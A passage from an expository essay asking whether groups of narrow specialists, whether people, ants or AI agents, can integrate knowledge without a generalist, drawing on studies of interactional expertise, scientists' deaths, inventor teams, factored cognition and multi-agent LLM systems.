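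Collins, who could not do the physics, found a gap between a test and the machine it was supposed to validate. But he had picked up the point from physicists, including a disaffected member of the project, and Barish had already thought about it. Collins accepts that nothing depended on his opinion and that the decision belonged to Barish.

### Larger games and harder questions

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes the first of a series of imitation games, which tested colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. The theory predicts a lopsided result, which a blog post, *studies of expertise and experience* (2008), explains using the example of blindness. Blind people should be able to pass as sighted because they have spent their lives hearing sighted people talk, but sighted people should fail to pass as blind because they have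 rarely spent long among blind people. Collins and Evans expected blind players to reach a limit somewhere and were surprised to find none.

A European grant of €2.26 million later paid for games in several countries. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* gives examples of what they tested, such as whether atheists can pass as Christians. In games between men and women, judges of both sexes identified the pretender more often than chance would explain, even though men and women talk to each other all their lives. These larger studies compare groups, so they cannot show that any one person has the expertise.

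Collins and Evans also propose the bolder hypothesis that talk alone can in principle make someone indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test of language. This is hard to test, because a player who fails may not have talked to the specialists for long enough, and one who passes may have had some practical experience. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical experience understood a field better. Collins and Evans reasonably reply that practical experience also brings more conversation, so it remains unclear which of the two improved their understanding.

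Critics disagree about how broadly to define interactional expertise. *On interactional expertise* argues that Collins weakens the concept by putting activists, journalists and critics on the same level as sociologists and science administrators. Plaisance and Kennedy want a broader definition so that more outsiders can contribute to research. Collins and Evans disagree, citing parents who blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for autism. The parents had read a good deal but could not tell which papers specialists took seriously.

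The dispute matters for large projects because Collins and Gary Sanders, who managed LIGO's construction, claimed in 2007 that managers of big science rely mainly on interactional expertise. A manager cannot practise every specialty but has to follow the arguments in each. This fits George Low's account of learning two Apollo spacecraft, but fits less well with the economic model in which a coordinator can be useless at every specialist skill. However, most such managers were once practising scientists or engineers, and Collins and Evans concede that the managers may be drawing on that experience instead. The managers' success therefore cannot show that talk alone is enough. For example, a former particle physicist who asks a good question about a laser may be drawing on past mistakes in interpreting prototypes.

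### Can a language model learn the talk?

Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but that an individual can learn it without having a body like theirs. The theory therefore does not require a language model to have a body, though any learner must spend time with people who speak the language.

Language models lack the company of specialists, according to Collins and Thorne (2026) in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper in which a physics professor attacked the design of their detectors. They ignored it, partly because they didn't know the journal or the author, and because the style was cranky in a familiar way. Physicists learn to make such judgements largely through conversation, like the constant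 talk that Knorr-Cetina recorded at CERN, while models learn mostly from text.

Knowledge can also spread through conversation before it is published. Early builders of one kind of laser who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. People who had talked with a successful group hung the capacitor just above the electrode, some without knowing why its position mattered.

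Collins and Thorne also doubt that better answers show better reasoning. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, but about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to what people had written about the trick in the meantime, or to corrections that developers had made by hand. They then invented a new version and gave it to a panel of models and a panel of humans, whose answers were starkly different. They expect the models to catch up in the same way. In 2025 they also asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism. The models rejected the link, as one would expect when the written record has settled the question.

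Their explanation is plausible for a famous puzzle, but it does not account for AI systems that prove theorems nobody had proved before. The 2025 models are also well out of date. The June 2026 paper *more problems of large language models* sorts failures into 13 kinds with an example of each, which shows that they happen but not how often.

However, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can study experts' decisions, put the unspoken knowledge behind them into words and help pass it on to novices. A model might therefore learn which papers physicists ignore from a record of their past choices, without hearing them talk. Knowing when to make an exception is harder, and one of the physicists who set the professor's paper aside mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

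Collins and Thorne allow that a model might one day sit in on physicists' conversations, as Collins did, but they say it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. Collins lacked one too, yet nine judges in an imitation game failed to pick him out. Since the game did not reveal this gap in Collins, it cannot show whether a model has closed it. Collins's question about power recycling is closer to what integration demands, because he had to notice that an expert's reassuring evidence came from a different kind of machine.

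If a model could do that in a field new to it, it could take on some of the work of a go-between or project manager. But it would then be a generally capable member of the group rather than a narrow component.

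## What happens when a star or a generalist is missing?

If managers like George Low hold large projects together by following several specialties at once, losing such a manager should hurt the project. But if the work is integrated mostly through interfaces, reviews and shared records, a competent successor should be able to take over with little change.

It is hard to compare projects that lost somebody with projects that did not, because people usually leave for a reason. A good engineer may see that a project is failing and find another job, so the departure looks like the cause of the failure. A sudden death, such as from a heart attack, has nothing to do with how a project is going. Several economists have therefore used unexpected deaths, and one wave of political dismissals, as natural experiments to study what scientists contribute to other people's work.

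### The coauthors of 112 scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed 5,267 faculty members at American medical schools who had each written at least one paper with an eminent life scientist who later died. The 112 stars were all aged 67 or under and still active in research when they died. The economists started with 248 deaths and excluded 136 that colleagues could have anticipated. They matched 96% of the coauthors, each to a scientist with a similar career and publication record whose own eminent coauthor was still alive.

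The economists counted each scientist's papers, giving more weight to those in widely cited journals. Suppose a coauthor's score falls from 20 a year to 17 after the star's death, while the matched scientist's score falls from 20 to 18.5. The coauthor's score might have fallen to 18.5 anyway, so the effect of the death is the gap between 17 and 18.5, or about 8%. The actual average effect was 8.2%. It took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. When the economists assigned invented dates of death to stars who were still alive, they found no effect.

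The average coauthor scored about 19 points a year, so an 8.2% loss is roughly 1.5 points, or half a paper in a journal whose articles receive three citations each a year. The loss is modest, but the ties were loose, since the average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the death.

The loss of the star's labour, though the simplest explanation, does not seem to account for the decline. If it did, the people who worked most closely with the star should have lost far more output than the rest. But output fell by about 7% among people with one or two joint papers and by about 10% among those with ten or more, a difference that could easily be chance. Output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%.

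Shared topics mattered more than joint work. Azoulay and colleagues compared the keywords on papers the star and each coauthor had written separately. The quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, and the others about 6.5%. (These figures come from the regression table, but the text gives 12.2% for the first group.) The gap between the groups is only just statistically significant. Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference.

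The economists conclude that the stars had supplied ideas to a scattered group of people working on related questions. They also tested whether the stars had mainly supplied money or connections. Coauthors did not lose more when the star had sat on a government funding panel or had held unusually large grants. They seemed to lose more when the star's work was heavily cited, but the evidence for that is weak. None of these tests could detect whether a star had privately recommended coauthors' work to journal editors.

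### Newcomers

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim by following research topics, instead of coauthors, after a star scientist's death. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm collected the articles closest to it in subject. This produced 3,076 small subfields, each with about 76 papers on average, for 452 dead scientists. They compared these with about 31,000 subfields around the work of living stars.

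After a star died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. For every 100 papers a subfield would otherwise have produced, collaborators therefore wrote about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else wrote about 97 instead of 89. The total rose slightly, though Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that it had stayed the same.

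Judged by citations, the extra papers were unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the authors had not been active in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on literature from outside it.

The stars had hardly been in a position to keep outsiders away, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a funding panel and only three had edited a journal. Entry was stronger after the death of a highly cited star (13%, against 4% for the less cited half), which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's old collaborators sat on funding panels. Both comparisons show only correlations, because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

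So the topic did not suffer the lasting loss that the coauthors did. Nobody assigned the newcomers to these subfields, which is good evidence that a scientific community can repair itself without central direction. But the repair depended on scientists who moved into a subject they had not worked on and brought knowledge from elsewhere, so it is poor evidence that the community's members could be narrow specialists.

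Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields like particle physics that consist of one or a few huge teams. If ATLAS lost the only person who understood both the calorimeter and the magnet, few outsiders would be ready to step in.

### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 Germany's Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included university staff. Having one Jewish grandparent was grounds for dismissal. Within two years the universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. The losses included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, who later helped to invent Monte Carlo simulation.

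Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used the dismissals to study how much scientists depend on their colleagues. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, and most of the vacant posts stayed empty for years. Waldinger compiled the publications of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared those who remained across these departments.

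Scientists in the departments that had lost the most colleagues did no worse than scientists elsewhere. This held even when Waldinger counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department. But losing one coauthor of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by about 16.5%. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers to study. The whole effect came from people who had published together within the previous four years.

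That last finding looks more like the loss of a working partner than the American result does. One possible reason is that a physicist in exile could no longer run experiments with former colleagues but could still send them ideas and criticism by post, whereas a death ends both.

The result for departments may not show that organizations in general easily survive the loss of a seventh of their members, because people in a university department often work on separate problems. Such a department resembles Simon's rooms with good insulation between them. Its members have little work to integrate, so losing one of them leaves little integration undone. An engineering team designing a single magnet would be a harder test.

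Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found in *Why Stars Matter* that hiring a star did not raise the overall productivity of a department's existing members. Colleagues in related areas became more productive, while those in unrelated areas became less so. The main benefit was that the department recruited better people afterwards, especially at mid-ranked universities. A star can evidently change an organization a good deal without combining anyone's work.

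### The people in the acknowledgements

Productivity is an odd way to identify the person who coordinates everyone else's work. Bill Tindall, who wrote memos on how to fly Apollo, would not have been a star by any count of papers. To capture more than productivity, *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) also measured helpfulness, based on how often other immunologists thanked a scientist in their papers' acknowledgements.

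Oettl studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died and measured the quality of the papers they wrote without the dead scientist. The baseline was the change after the death of someone neither unusually productive nor unusually helpful. Relative to that baseline, quality fell by 16% when the dead scientist had been both, and by 14% when the scientist had been helpful but of average productivity. Oettl detected no difference from the baseline when the scientist had been highly productive but not especially helpful.

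The quality of the papers fell, as measured by citations and the standing of the journals, but their number did not. Losing someone who had given criticism and advice did more damage than losing someone who had supplied materials or run tests.

This comes closer to integration than the other studies of deaths. A colleague who reads a draft and asks whether the cells in one experiment are comparable with those in another is doing what Collins did when he asked about power recycling. But authors also thank people out of politeness, or because a powerful person might review the paper. Useful criticism may also stay within one specialty.

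This whole approach cannot easily separate integration from the other ways a star helps colleagues. A star may also give them ideas, help them win grants, lend them a reputation or keep their rivals away, and their publications could fall when any of this stops. A good integrator may even reduce the number of papers. If an immunologist notices that two laboratories have used different strains of mice, which makes their joint result worthless, the laboratories publish one paper fewer. They might publish more after the immunologist's death.

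A closer test would compare teams that lost the only member familiar with two of their specialties to teams that lost an equally productive specialist. It would also have to count the mistakes each team failed to catch, which publication records rarely show.

### Three fields in one head

Studies of inventors compare teams that have generalists with teams that do not. In these studies, a generalist is someone with experience in several technical fields. The specialists also have general intelligence, so the studies compare only broad knowledge with deep knowledge.

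Suppose a team has one inventor who has worked only on batteries, one only on antennas and one only on displays. A second team has one inventor who has worked on all three, one only on batteries and one only on antennas. Both teams cover three fields, but the average member has worked in one field on the first team and about 1.7 on the second.

Melero and Palomeras, in *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?*, studied 39,894 American teams that patented inventions in electrical engineering and electronics between 1985 and 1999. They compared teams within the same firm, allowing for team size and for the number and quality of members' earlier patents. Teams whose average member had experience in one more field received 2.4% more citations from later patents, or 3.7% more under a broader definition of fields.

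The advantage is small. More strikingly, once Melero and Palomeras allowed for the breadth of individual members, covering more fields as a team had no significant effect. In Imas and colleagues' model, a coder and a writer gain a great deal simply because their skills are complementary, but among these inventors, complementary knowledge seems to have helped only when one person had some of it in more than one field. The evidence for this is less clear than the sample size suggests, because breadth and variety nearly always rise together (their correlation is close to 0.9).

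Melero and Palomeras argue that breadth may help because a team recombines ideas better when at least one member understands most of them. A generalist can also explain a battery engineer's jargon to an antenna engineer, and can tell whether either of them is working hard, which people from other fields cannot easily judge.

They tested only part of this. Teams with broader members did produce more original inventions, meaning ones that cited earlier patents from a wider range of fields, but originality accounted for only about a tenth of the advantage in citations. They attribute the rest mostly to better communication, less conflict and less shirking, but they didn't observe any of these. The advantage could also arise because an invention with uses in several fields attracts citations from all of them, whether or not its parts fit together especially well.

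Generalists may be in short supply even if teams need them. The ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone long live the specialist* describes a Swiss study of more than 30,000 biomedical researchers, in which specialization gave a scientist's career a significant and lasting advantage. This is consistent with the patent study, since breadth can help a team but hold back the career of the member who provides it. When a researcher spends two years learning a neighbouring subject, the whole team shares the benefit, but only that researcher loses the time.

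It also means that generalists are not a random sample. Perhaps only unusually able or secure people can risk being generalists, and their teams would have done well anyway. Bisset (2026), in *Specialisation and the Career Outcomes of Inventors*, studies individual careers and tries to account for the fact that inventors select themselves into specialized work. Melero and Palomeras's controls for past patents only partly account for ability.

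### Flat teams and tall ones

A team can also limit what its members contribute by giving them bounded roles. In *Division of Labor in Collaborative Knowledge Production* (2020), Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann examined statements of who did what on more than 12,000 articles and found that larger teams divide the work more finely. But a statement that someone "performed the experiments" doesn't show whether that person also spotted a flaw in the analysis.

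In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022), Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied how many team members help to lead. They used nearly 90,000 authors' reports of their own contributions to separate people who direct and present the research from people who support it, then estimated the share of leaders for some 16 million papers. A team of ten with two leaders has a share of 0.2 and counts as tall, while one with six leaders has a share of 0.6 and is much flatter.

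Flat teams produced more novel work. Tall teams more often developed existing ideas, and their papers drew more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. The pattern held for the same person in flat and tall teams of the same size, so differences between scientists don't fully explain it, but differences between projects might. Someone extending an established method can safely hand out narrow assignments, while someone with an untested idea may need several people to think about the whole of it. In that case, the novelty of the idea would lead to a flat team, not the other way round.

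### When the connections are settled

Melero and Palomeras do not think that every team needs a generalist. An aircraft's cabin crew, for example, may gain more from deep skill, because its members either work separately or coordinate in a standard way. In a later version of their study, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015), they argue that generalists are especially valuable under uncertainty and that a lack of specialists can hold a team back.

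Evidence from mathematics suggests that specialists can have the advantage over generalists when a field is changing fast. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019), Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili studied theoretical mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when a great deal of Soviet mathematics suddenly reached the West, affecting some areas much more than others. Generalists did best where change was slower, but specialists gained the advantage where it sped up, because they knew enough to use the new results.

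The study looked at individual mathematicians, who have less to fit together than a team of engineers does. Still, it suggests that Henderson and Clark's distinction between knowledge of components and knowledge of how they connect may explain more than the speed of change does. When many new theorems appear quickly in one area, the components change, and a specialist is the best person to absorb them. When the connections changed, as in Kasper's aligners, deep knowledge of each part did not help.

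No study described here tests that explanation directly, but it fits the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. Although the thrusters and the navigation methods were familiar, the connection between them had changed. The explanation also fits Jim Kent's assembly of the genome, which a program could carry out once he had written the rules. A team can probably do without its generalist for a long time if the connections between its specialists' work are settled. But somebody has to notice when those connections change, and the specialists may each have no reason to look.

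## Can a group be general if its members are not?

Studies of inventors, immunologists and mathematicians cannot test claim (c), that no part is generally intelligent. A better test needs a group whose members can't grasp the whole task, or one in which researchers have limited or measured each member's understanding.

### Logarithms from people who could only add

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables for the Revolution's new decimal division of the circle. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalls that he could not expect to live long enough to finish, even with improved methods. Then he found Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a second-hand bookshop and opened it at random to the chapter on the division of labour, which describes how workers make pins.

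De Prony organized his workers in three tiers. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and planners turned these into instructions. About ninety people with no mathematical training then did the calculations, which required only addition and subtraction. According to History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers*, hairdressers who had lost their work in the Revolution were especially good at this because they were so careful.

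A table of squares shows how the method gets rid of multiplication.

| *n* | *n*² | Increase from the row above | Change in that increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

To find 6², a calculator adds 2 to 9, the difference between 4² and 5², and gets 11, then adds 11 to 25 and gets 36. Repeating these two steps gives every later square. The calculator can follow them without knowing that they work because (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1, which grows by 2 whenever *n* grows by 1.

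In a table of logarithms, the last column of differences never becomes exactly constant, however many columns one adds, but it comes very close over a short stretch. The planners had to decide how long a stretch could safely be and how many digits to carry. If the constant in the last column is wrong by 1, the answer is wrong by *k*(*k* + 1)/2 after *k* rows, which is 5,050 after a hundred.

Catching a calculator's slip takes much less knowledge. Suppose someone writes 12 instead of 11 in the row for 6² and continues correctly. The error grows by 1 in each row, and 10² comes out as 105 instead of 100. If a planner has worked out 10² separately, anyone who can compare two numbers will see that something went wrong.

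History of Information gives eight years for the work, while Peaucelle (2012) dates the calculation to between 1794 and 1797. Ninety people produced far more mathematics than any of them understood, and a machine could have replaced them. De Prony's method inspired Charles Babbage's 1822 design for a Difference Engine, which was to do such additions mechanically.

The bottom tier is therefore an example of narrow work adding up to a large intellectual result, but the whole organization is not an example of (c). The calculators could tabulate any function that the upper tiers had reduced to differences. They could not have helped with a function that nobody had prepared, or with the question of whether the country needed such tables.

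### Questions cut into small pieces

De Prony's mathematicians understood the problem before anyone divided it. Ought, a research organization, wanted to know whether a group could manage without anyone who saw the whole. Its name for this is factored cognition: people work together on a hard question, but each sees only a small piece of it. The experiments used no machine learning, though Ought ran them to find out whether certain proposals for making AI safe could work. (Researchers have since tried extreme versions of this with language models.)

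Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes two web apps for the experiments. Mosaic had a fixed structure: a person could answer a question or break it into smaller ones, and others could break those up again. Relay let participants find their own ways of dividing the work.

Three people can work out which of two trains reaches Lyon first without any of them seeing the whole problem. One looks up the first train and answers 17.40, another looks up the second and answers 16.55, and a third compares the times and picks the second train. But if the traveller is leaving on a Sunday and the second person used the weekday timetable, the answer may be wrong, and the third person, who sees only the two times, has no reason to object. Whoever wrote the smaller questions should have specified the day.

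Ought hoped that participants would also manage the work. They might have to answer questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?", and Ought expected such reasoning to be critical to both the promise and the difficulty of the idea. If this worked, the group would organize itself through the same small steps it used to answer questions, which de Prony's calculators could not do.

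*Solving math problems by relay* reports that groups struggled to solve their mathematics problems, possibly because of the problems themselves, the make-up of the teams or the software. The experimenter drew no conclusion about the larger scientific question and mainly learned how to design better software for such groups.

In another experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants could reject some bad arguments because one step looked implausible, but they often disagreed about which steps were sound. Even if people judge each step correctly 90% of the time, all five steps of a sound five-step argument will pass only about 59% of the time. Letting three people vote on each step raises this to about 87% if their mistakes are independent.

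Voting won't catch an error in a step of an argument if the step omits the information that would reveal the error. A film review might read, "My nephew says this film never drags. He slept through half of it." A step might quote only "this film never drags" and infer that the reviewer enjoyed the film. A hundred people who had not read the review could all approve that step.

These failures are weak evidence against factored cognition because the experiments were small. Splitting each question into three for eight levels gives 9,841 questions in all, which would take about 820 hours at five minutes each. This is why Ought was interested in automating parts of the process.

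The experiment could also test only whether a group needs someone who sees the whole problem. Its participants lacked context, but they could still read an unfamiliar question, work out what it meant and invent a way to divide it. Even a success would not have shown what happens when the members can't understand a new question at all.

### A wheel that got faster

A group can also improve something by keeping what works, without anyone dividing the problem. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in Lille, France, with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions. Participants had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five. There were 14 chains.

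The average speed of the wheel rose from about 124 metres an hour on the last attempt of the first person in each chain to about 146 on the last attempt of the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last about 4.5, so understanding had apparently not improved as the wheel got faster.

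In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This hardly changed the wheel's speed, and most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. The wheel goes faster when its weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to spin, and when they are off balance, which gives it a better start. People who inherited a theory about one of these effects understood that effect better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements that the theory left out. Similarly, Kasper's engineers judged a new machine by what had mattered in the old one.

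François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon thought the test of understanding was flawed. It offered three answers for each pair (the first wheel, the second, or no difference), but "no difference" was never right. They suspected that participants expected all three answers to come up about equally often (*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Springer Nature Communities). Someone who understood the wheel perfectly but chose "no difference" a third of the time would score only 6.7 out of 10, while someone who understood nothing but never chose it would average 5. A score of 4.5 is therefore hard to interpret. The Lyon group built its own wheel, wrote longer tests without the "no difference" option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

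*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third research group's version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg, in which the wheel again became faster. Participants' scores on the original ten pairs, this time without the "no difference" option, were unrelated to the speeds they achieved. But the theories they wrote became more accurate over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the ten-pair test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. Their own measure also has a weakness, because participants read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so a good theory might spread partly through copying.

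The original claim that understanding did not improve now looks doubtful. A weaker claim still holds, because even in Lille the participants got close to the best wheel with theories that were mostly incomplete. But they started with sensible intuitions. The weights could be arranged in 12⁴ (20,736) ways, and a chain of five people had only 25 attempts. Olivier Morin, a critic of the Lille group's interpretation, told Scientific American that "Learners do not tinker at random" (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*).

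The participants had a very narrow task, in which they adjusted four settings and learned the wheel's speed after every attempt. If the goal had changed to making the wheel stop halfway down the track, the settings they inherited would have been little help. But someone who understood why an unbalanced wheel starts quickly might have worked out where to begin.

### Eighty ants and twenty-six people

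An ant is closer to a narrow component than any student is. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people the same puzzle in different sizes. Both had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. Pushing the long end of the T into the first slit does not lead to a solution, though it is the obvious first move.

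*Ants vs. Humans* (Weizmann Institute, 2024) tested ants alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, and people alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The ants mistook the load for food and tried to bring it home. Some of the human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses so that, like the ants, they could communicate only by pulling.

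Very few single ants solved the puzzle. In *My Notes on*, a blog post about the research, Giancotti puts the success rate at about half for the small groups of ants and 100% for the large ones, given enough attempts. A computer model with simple rules reproduces much of this behaviour. In the model, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest, and after about ten seconds she starts pulling in whatever direction the load is already moving.

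A larger group of ants moves a load more steadily. When one ant turns round, a seventh of the effort changes direction in a group of seven, but only an eightieth in a group of 80. A large group therefore keeps going the same way for longer, and when the load meets a wall it slides along until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory that belongs to the group. It is a better example of group cognition than Hutchins's ship, because no ant knows which way the load was moving a minute ago, whereas a sailor could read and understand every item on the ship's chart.

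People did better than ants on average, but they gained little or nothing from working in groups. Giancotti estimates that about 60% of individuals solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts, against about 17% of the silent groups and 75% of the groups that could talk. *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the Weizmann Institute laboratory's own summary, is less favourable to the groups that could talk, reporting that they did only as well as their average member and no better than their best. The silent groups kept trying the most obvious moves, perhaps because each person pulled in the direction they expected everyone else to choose.

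So a way of communicating that suits simple members can waste the abilities of clever ones. Connecting capable AI systems through a very restricted interface might cause the same problem, but one puzzle involving a heavy load is weak evidence that it would.

The ants are the best evidence here that a group can have an ability that all its members lack, even when none of them has general intelligence, but they show only one such ability. Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the maze, and the goal comes from the nest. Those rules may well work in other mazes where sliding along a wall leads to a gap, but if someone had latched the second slit shut, 80 ants would have kept pulling without opening the latch.

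### Do clever members make clever groups?

De Prony's calculators and the ants each did one kind of task, but a group might also have a broader ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, for general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examines whether groups have a similar factor, which researchers now call *c*.

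In one study, 192 small groups did a variety of tasks. Tasks of this kind typically include solving visual patterns, planning a shopping trip, brainstorming and unscrambling words. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, one factor, called *c*, accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. It also predicted how well groups later played draughts against a computer or completed an architectural design. But the correlation between *c* and the average intelligence of a group's members was only 0.15, which means the two share about 2% of their variation.

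Groups did better when their members took equal turns in conversation and were good at reading emotions. The finding about reading emotions depends on a test in which people judge what someone feels from a photograph of their eyes. Many people score near the top, so the test may not distinguish well between them.

In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that a group's general ability depends largely on its members' intelligence. *High-performing teams* notes that in their results individual IQ "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences", which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.9. On this view, *c* is mostly the members' own intelligence, which weakens the case that good organization could make up for modest members.

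Other researchers had trouble finding *c* at all. LSE Business Review's *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) reports that some online groups lacked it. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her coauthors to reproduce *c* had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. But their review didn't support Bates and Gupta's figure either. Average IQ correlated at just 0.06 with performance on separate tasks across 366 groups, which may mean there is no relationship. The correlation for *c* was 0.26 across 857 groups. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

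The largest analysis supports Woolley. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for *c*. The best predictor of *c* was how well a group worked together, which Carnegie Mellon University describes as about twice as important as the members' skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it does not settle the concern about independent replication. Groups may also work well together partly because their members are able.

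Part of the disagreement could come from how researchers form groups. Individual IQ scores typically vary by about 15 points around the average. If researchers put four people together at random, the groups' average scores vary by only about 7.5 points, because high and low scorers tend to cancel out. This smaller variation makes the effect of average IQ harder to detect, and student volunteers may vary even less.

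Neither side's figures provide much evidence about (c), even if one side is right, because everyone in these groups could read the instructions, learn an unfamiliar task in minutes and follow what the others said. Among such people, some extra IQ points might make little difference to the group. That would not apply to a member who could unscramble words but not understand what a shopping trip was, and no study in this dispute included one. The groups moved easily between the kinds of task the researchers chose, which neither de Prony's calculators nor the ants could do, but each member could have attempted every one of those tasks alone.

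### Facts that only one member knows

Generally intelligent members of a group can still fail to tell each other what they know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with small groups that had to choose a candidate for student president. They gave some facts to everyone and others to only one member. The best candidate was obvious to anyone who had all the facts, but each member's share made another candidate look better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

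Suppose three people must choose between candidates A and B. A has six merits and B has four, all equally important. Everyone knows all four of B's merits, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Before they meet, each counts four merits for B and two for A, so all three prefer B.

Discussion only partly corrects this, because the merits everyone knows are more likely to come up, which favours B. If each person mentions each fact with a probability of one half, a merit that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, while a merit that only one person knows comes up half the time. On average the group hears 3.5 merits for B and three for A. Including what they already knew, each member leaves the meeting aware of about four merits for each candidate, so A, the better candidate, looks only as good as B. In practice people may also see little reason to keep talking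 once they learn that they all arrived with the same favourite.

The effect has held up very well. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Hong and Page's simulated problem solvers, by contrast, always share their improvements.

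This is a problem for the view that general intelligence is what integrates specialist knowledge, because a very simple procedure would do better than the conversation. If each person had to enter every merit they knew on a shared form, a program with no knowledge of what a president does could remove the duplicates, count six merits for A and four for B, and choose correctly.

However, the psychologists had already decided which facts counted as merits and how much each was worth. A real committee has to decide that for itself. One member may know that A is about to move to another university, but a form with space only for merits has no place for that fact.

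## What do teams of AI agents show?

Researchers studying a team of AI agents can decide exactly what each member knows, read every message, swap in a weaker member and run the meeting again, which Stasser and Titus could not do with their students. They could also test claim (c), that no part is generally intelligent, by building a team entirely from narrow parts. But most researchers build their teams from language models, which have broad abilities.

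### Planning a trip to New York

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) gives the example of agents planning a four-day trip from Boston to New York on a $500 budget. One agent plans and acts as orchestrator, a second looks for flights, a third looks for hotels and a fourth adds up the cost. Each is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions and messages, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next action. The agents send each other ordinary text, and in some systems they also share a memory, such as a file they can all read.

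Suppose the flight agent finds a return ticket for $180 and the hotel agent finds three nights at $120 each. A one-line program could flag that the total of $540 is $40 over budget, but finding a way to save the $40 is harder. A flight one day later might save a night in the hotel, but the planner can't know this if the flight agent reported only a price. A single agent keeps everything it has read in one place, while a team has to compress it into messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call the resulting loss of information a coordination tax.

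Orogat and colleagues built this trip planner in two popular software frameworks. In the first, the developer set the order of work in advance, and the job took four calls to the model. In the second, the planner delegated work as it ran, and the job took seven calls and about 19 times as much input text.

All four agents were copies of one model, GPT-4o-mini, as is common in AI teams. The hotel "specialist" is a general model whose instructions limit its role to hotels, and it could have looked for the flights instead. If the team succeeds, it does so with every member's general abilities available throughout, as in a physics collaboration.

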